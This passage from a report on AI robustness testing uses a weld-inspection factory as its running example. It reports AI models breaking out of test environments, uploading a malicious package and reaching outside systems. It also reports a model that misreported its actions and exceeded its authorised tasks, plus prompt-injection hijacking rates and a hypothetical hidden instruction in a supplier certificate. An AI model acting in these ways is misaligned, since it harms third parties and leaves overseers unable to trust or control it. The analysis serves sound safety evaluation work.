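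Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and attributed much of the variation to rigid scoring methods, such as programs that accept an answer only in one format. Answers that change with the prompt therefore need the same spot check as failed metamorphic tests.

Long conversations seem to cause more trouble. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. The 15 models they tested performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, performance stayed at about 95% of the original, so the splitting itself did little harm. The models' best attempts became only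 somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Newer models may do better. Until the factory has tested its own model, planners could put all the facts in the first message and start a new conversation when one goes wrong.

Malicious instructions in retrieved text are a separate problem. A dishonest supplier could hide a sentence in a certificate telling the assistant to approve the steel, and the model might treat it as a request from the factory. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (US AI Safety Institute, NIST, 2025) reports tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated workplaces. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while one that testers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. In another test, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had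 an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so the agent must have resisted some attacks consistently.

A low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous when an attacker can try many times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their rules, through direct requests and retrieved text. Just over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. If the factory's assistant obeyed 1% of malicious certificates, a supplier who sent 50 different ones would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The factory should therefore report the success rate per attacker as well as per attempt, and keep a person in charge of approving steel.

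Protections around the model can lower these rates. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) describes 123 test cases in which testers used web pages or emails to try to misdirect an agent that controls a browser. The attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the company's new protections and 11.2% with them. The developer can't measure this effect for the factory's assistant, because the factory chooses most of the assistant's protections.

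### How the surrounding software changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each game and returns its moves. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

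| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also differ in reasoning effort, but at maximum effort the harness alone made a difference of 35.9 points. The harness also affected robustness, since changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 3.2 in the Provider Adapter. This comparison slightly overstates the adapter's robustness because scores near 100% have little room to vary.

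The 99.9% run, which used the better harness, cost about $18,800, compared with $26,100 for the 62.7% run. The adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on the combinations of game and effort setting that the model solved in both runs.

OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing old text tripled its score. According to The Decoder, the model had scored 7.8% in the official harness, and ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies' models. Buyers need a common harness to compare models, but once they have chosen a model, they need to know how it performs in the software they will use.

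Mixing model results with harness results leads to bad comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Neither score predicts how well the factory's assistant will investigate a failed tank, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. But the factory can cheaply run a similar comparison by giving the assistant the same 100 tasks with and without stored reasoning, and repeat it whenever it changes how the software handles long conversations.

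### Benchmarks that age

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming problems from real projects. A model submits a fix for each problem, and a program tests whether it works. Developers used the benchmark for years to compare models, but OpenAI concluded in an audit published in February 2026 that the scores no longer measured coding ability well.

The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 82 of them (59.4%), the tests rejected correct solutions. Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 83.6%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that reproduced the original fix from its training could pass a faulty test that a better but different solution would fail. By September, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress,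 had rated the benchmark as flawed.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because the auditors chose the problems most likely to be faulty. But it shows why failures need checking as a benchmark ages. A handful of faulty tests hardly mattered when models solved few of the problems, but may account for many of the remaining failures once models solve most of them.

The factory can refresh its private test tasks every month, as it does with its weld photographs. It might take ten recent failed tanks, have an engineer write down the correct repair for each, and ask a second engineer to check every task that the assistant fails.

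### Tests that cause harm

Unlike a weld classifier, which produces a label, an agent can act during its test. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

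In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI didn't find out for a week, according to Fortune (2026). Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report, also names Meta among the companies whose models left their test environments that summer.

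Faster detection doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company had expected staff to pause such activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, explains that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the command.

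The factory faces smaller risks of the same kind. If it tests the assistant on the live ordering system, a wrong answer could lead a welder to cut open a sound tank. The factory should test on a copy, and a technician should first confirm with an ordinary program that the test computer can't reach the live system. In the earlier rule for deciding whether a check is worth doing, C, the cost of the check, should also include the expected harm from a faulty test.

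However, isolation makes a test less realistic. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that after the summer's incidents, the company decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. An agent that has seen only stored pages may find the live web different, so its first live tasks need narrow permissions and close supervision.

### A fault found shortly before release

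On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not always disclose accurately what it had done and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

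OpenAI lost the October release and at least part of the training specific to this version. Neither Rai nor Mint reports how much work was lost. The company hoped to keep the base model, the network as it was before reinforcement learning, and planned to put it through more reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The repair resembles the one for a brittle weld classifier, whose developer returns to training but keeps the photographs. It will work only if the fault didn't originate in the base model.

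The case doesn't prove that OpenAI should have checked earlier, because the public accounts don't establish when the fault arose, which earlier versions the company tested for it, or what an earlier repair would have cost. If the behaviour appeared only in the last weeks of training, a test before then would not have found it.

There are some hints that earlier tests could have revealed the overstepping. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Training for persistence may have caused the overstepping, in which case a test after each round of training might have revealed it. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain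 attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% and 6.3% of runs, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off for the test of Astra. This finding was a good reason to watch for the problem in the next version, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI did.

### Safety arguments before training continues

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also proposed moving some of the scrutiny to an earlier stage, training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational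 north star" because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

In the argument, the developer would have to explain how training discourages bad behaviour, how the test environment contains the model, and how monitoring would detect a failure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed measures, such as tamper-proof records of what agents do and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

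*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes a review process in which a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. After the Hugging Face incident, it held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. In its post on the path to Astra, OpenAI dates the restart to 28 August, after it had set new safety and security requirements. Help Net Security reports that the precautions significantly delayed research and required an estimated 20% more computing for the model activity being monitored.

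One objection is that a list of dangers can't be complete. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from advanced AI, makes this point about earlier safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. It expects very capable systems to behave in ways nobody could have anticipated. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines, though he considers them far better than current practice. A dissent can add dangers that the training team missed, but its author has the same limited knowledge. The objection is a strong reason not to treat an accepted safety case as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to write one.

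thezvi also wants every attempt at a forbidden action to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This seems right, because blocked attempts provide evidence about the model before anyone suffers harm. The factory could likewise count every order above €500 that its program rejects.

Another objection is that rules depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A veto does little if nobody dares to use it shortly before a launch. OpenAI's answer is to make senior leaders directly responsible for the safety case and include that responsibility in their performance reviews, but outsiders can't easily judge whether this works.

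Independent assessors could help. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect models planning to do so. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they are getting less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

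By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It acknowledged that this slows releases. It has also proposed industry-wide rules that would require developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the proposal leaves open how the rules would be enforced.

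OpenAI wants to base that level largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also not reflect gains from the surrounding software. GPT-6 Astra would have the same perplexity in both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, although one of them raised its score by more than 35 points.

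## Evidence required by European law and by sector rules

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary unless a contract requires them. In the European Union, the AI Act will make robustness a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Cars, aircraft and medical devices also have their own rules or guidance. The weld figures in this section are again invented.

### What Article 15 requires

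Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. It sets no numerical threshold, so the provider (the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name) has to choose a level and justify it.

The article also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 8 ties this duty to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Without that limit, no system could literally comply, because the factory could always add more protection, such as another lamp.

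The Act treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity matter, whereas ISO/IEC counts adversarial inputs under robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements both demand resilience against disruptions to performance. The distinction still affects the paperwork, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, treats the two requirements differently. A system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but not the robustness part.

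Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. In an example from AESIA, the system that sorts complaints runs in several data centres, so a failure in one doesn't stop the service. This protects against hardware failures but not against the model's own errors. If the weld classifier misses 4 cracks in 100, a second copy will miss the same 4. The pressure test is a better backup because it detects cracks in a different way.

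Systems that keep learning after release must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The weld classifier would have this problem if it learned only from welds it had labelled "cracked". AESIA recommends the same precautions when staff retrain a system for an update. This is sensible because the bias is the same whether the system retrains itself every night or the developer retrains it twice a year.

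Article 15 requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness too, along with known circumstances that could affect performance. Besides the 96% accuracy figure, the weld classifier's instructions should therefore state that accuracy fell by 1.1 points at 300 lux on plate up to 9 millimetres, and that the factory must send thicker plate to an inspector. The provider must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, including signed and dated test reports.

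### Separate duties for general-purpose models

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. Providers of these models must document them and inform the companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires its provider to evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

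None of this shows that a product built on the model is robust. If a company turned a language model into a high-risk inspection system, the company itself would have to produce the evidence for Article 15. The 2026 amendment gives more help to anyone who turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, by requiring the original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give technical access for testing. But the provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a buyer should look for such a statement before building anything.

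### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council published the amendment on 24 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (unchanged) |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
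| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Parliament and Council, if one unit was lawfully sold before the date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. The explanation in the amendment doesn't say whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, the rule could discourage suppliers from fixing a weak network, because the improved version would lose the exemption.

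It is unclear whether the weld classifier is high-risk. Annex I lists EU law on pressure equipment among its product laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment. The amendment excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control, but includes those whose failure would endanger health and safety. A classifier that checks only the appearance of seams would be excluded, while one that looks for cracks in pressure tanks seems closer to the second group. However, the Act defines a safety component as part of a product or an AI system, and the classifier may not count as part of the tank because it stays in the factory. The factory needs legal advice, and until it has some, it would be safer to collect the evidence as if Article 15 applied.

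If the classifier controls the repair robot, machinery law may apply instead. Under the amendment, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The missing European standard

A provider normally shows compliance by following a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No harmonised standard covers robustness yet.

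The plan was to cover robustness in prEN 18229, a series of draft European standards on trustworthy AI. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, the series was meant to answer the Commission's requests on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In May 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, still assigned accuracy and robustness to Part 2. AESIA's guide of December 2025 also names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness.

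The committee has since divided the work differently. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as "Transparency", and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives it the same title. According to StandICT.eu, accuracy moved to Part 4. DIN registered Part 5, "Robustness", on 4 August 2026, but its entry lists no draft.

DIN offers a draft of Part 2 that still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, but the abstract describes a document on transparency. The draft probably contains little about robustness.

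Part 5 may come too late for the first deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies responsible for the series, decided to speed up their AI standards so that they would be available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. The consultation on their quality management standard, EN 18286, was then a few weeks away. Portail Qualité lists that standard as published by July 2026, so consultation and publication took about nine months at most. If consultation on Part 5 began in April 2027 and these steps took as long, the standard would be published around January 2028, a month after the duties for Annex III begin. This is a rough estimate from one precedent, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard.

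Until then, providers have to argue from the text of Article 15. They can draw on the ISO/IEC 24029 series for methods, as Mavroyiannos and colleagues did for their EU project. In December 2023, CEN and CENELEC adopted the overview from that series as a European technical report, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Adoption makes the overview a respectable reference but gives no presumption of conformity. EN 18286 can help a provider organise its work, but good organisation does not guarantee a robust network.

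### The Spanish supervisor's guide

AESIA's guide is one of the more detailed public documents on robustness under Article 15. It divides the work between the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). For the weld classifier, the provider would be the developer and the deployer would be the factory.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Set metrics and minimum values; check recognised features and separability | No separate task |
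| Verification and validation | Check coverage of the domain and the effect of disturbances, on hardware that matches the final system | No separate task |
| Installation | State the hardware needed; check the effects of numerical precision | Follow the instructions exactly |
| Operation | Supply dashboards, alerts and a channel for reports | Watch the metrics, train staff and report errors |
| Updates | Repeat the evaluation and revise the documentation | Check for declining performance and report it |

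If the provider can no longer guarantee the documented robustness, it has to correct the system or, if that is impossible, revise the documentation and notify the deployers. This arrangement depends on the deployer noticing a decline. A dashboard that shows only brightness and confidence wouldn't reveal missed cracks, so the developer and the factory should agree on who pays for the weekly labelled sample.

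The guide is less reliable on methods. It says that verification doesn't require running the program on real data, yet in one example the assessors verify a system by running it on altered complaints. Another example describes a "formal method" that compares the system's answers with those of a function based on word frequencies. This may be a useful cross-check, but it doesn't prove anything about a whole set of inputs. The guide also suggests ethical software licences as a way to certify robustness, although a licence only restricts what people may do with a system.

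AESIA states that the guide is not legally binding and does not replace or develop the law. Readers could easily forget this, because the guide often uses "must" or "shall", even for things that Article 15 doesn't mention. For example, AESIA tells providers of systems that keep learning to maintain a public database of lessons from failures. AESIA also promised to update the guide after the 2026 amendment, so users should check for a version newer than December 2025.

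### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Cars, aviation and medical devices have more specific schemes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends older car standards on hardware faults and on systems that are unsafe even when nothing has broken. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper and proposed detailed specifications based on this work in November 2025. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It also published draft guidance on the life cycle of such devices in January 2025.

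| Stage | Road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800) | Aviation (EASA) | Medical devices (FDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | AI safety requirements derived from hazards to the vehicle | Description of the operational design domain | Intended use, users and risks |
| Data | Requirements and checks for each data set | Evidence that the data are complete and representative | Sources, labels and separation of training and test data |
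| Trained model | Tests against the safety requirements and analysis of errors | Evidence of stability and robustness before implementation | Performance overall and for relevant groups of patients |
| Installed system | Tests of the AI system, then of the vehicle | Repeated verification on the target hardware | Tests of the finished device in its intended use |
| Operation | Field monitoring and responses to new risks | Monitoring of safety in service | Monitoring plan, and changes approved in advance |

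EASA's scheme is the clearest about when to test. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. A trained model adds a second V, which makes a W. The team prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it at the middle peak, then converts it for the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again at the end. The second check is necessary because conversion can make a model less robust. In dim light, the weld classifier's accuracy dropped by 2.5 points before conversion and by 4.2 afterwards, so a team that stopped at the middle peak would have approved a system that exceeds the 3-point limit.

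The FDA's main contribution concerns updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. If the weld classifier were a medical device, its plan might allow yearly retraining on photographs from the same camera, but not a change of camera. The plan might also require that no perturbation cause a drop of more than 3 points and that no more than 1% of welds be newly misclassified.

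This gives developers a reason to decide early what counts as a good update. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified and documented at the first one. In both cases, the plan should require fresh test data for each new version, as in the tests before release.

The schemes differ in legal force. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary. The FDA's guidance contains recommendations, but a manufacturer that ignores them has to convince the agency another way. In the EU, Article 15 will apply directly to high-risk medical devices. It applies only indirectly to aircraft and cars, because the EU institutions have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors.

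### An assurance case for the weld classifier

ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. The safety cases that OpenAI proposed for training runs are one type. Whoever writes the case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and keeps dividing until a test, record or analysis can support each one.

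For the weld classifier, the main claim could be that at most one cracked weld a month leaves the factory. The case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements cover the conditions on the production line | Domain description, hazard review, incident records |
| The network misses at most 10% of cracks under those conditions | Release test in dim light: 36 of 500 cracks missed, upper limit 9.5% |
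| The pressure test catches nine out of ten cracks that the network misses | Pressure-test records from the past five years |
| Staff will notice if performance declines | Weekly samples, plates with known cracks, alarm rules |

With 100 cracked welds a month, the network may miss 10, and the pressure test would catch 9 of those. The argument looks sound.

An assessor checks line by line whether the evidence is about the same thing as the claim. The file listed in the release test is the original network, but the production line runs the converted one. The second claim therefore has no evidence for the installed system, and the factory has to repeat the test on that system.

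The third claim has a less obvious gap. The pressure-test records predate the network, so they show how well the test catches cracks that inspectors missed. The network may miss different cracks, such as tight hairline ones that also hold under pressure. If the test catches only seven in ten of those, three cracked welds a month could leave the factory instead of one. More robustness tests on the network wouldn't reveal this, because they don't measure how well the pressure test catches the cracks the network misses.

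The factory can estimate how much evidence it needs. If the pressure test caught all 8 cracks that the network missed during a two-month shadow run, the 95% lower confidence limit on the test's detection rate would be 0.05^(1/8), or 69%. The test would have to catch 29 such cracks in a row to support a rate of 90%, which would take more than seven months at about four missed cracks a month.

It may be quicker to use the 36 cracked welds that the original network missed in dim light during the release test. If the factory kept them and can test them in a pressure rig, detecting all 36 would give a lower limit of 92%. The factory would still have to check that the converted network misses similar cracks. If even one weld held under pressure, the lower limit would fall below 90%, and the factory would need more welds or a stricter limit on the network.

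### Whether paperwork can replace testing

Critics of assurance cases worry that a persuasive document can take the place of evidence. An author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting facts, and a reader can mistake a long document for a thorough one. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, the year after the case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had treated it largely as a box-ticking exercise because they already assumed the aircraft was safe.

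The usual reply is that a bad safety case is a reason to write better ones. Haddon-Cave himself recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having people who know the equipment write them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

The reply is convincing for the weld example. Test reports alone would have contained the same pressure-test records, but nobody would have had a reason to ask which cracks they covered. The reply is weaker as a general defence, because it depends on an assessor having the time, knowledge and authority to ask such questions. There also seems to be little measured evidence that organisations with assurance cases have fewer accidents than similar organisations without them.

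The factory can reduce the risk with two rules. First, every claim at the bottom of the case needs evidence that could have contradicted it, such as a test with a threshold fixed in advance. The developer's long experience with welds wouldn't qualify. Second, the assessor should be able to order a new test and hold back the release until the result arrives. Before the assessor sees the case, an inspector who had no part in the project could also spend a day writing an argument that a cracked tank will leave the factory next winter.
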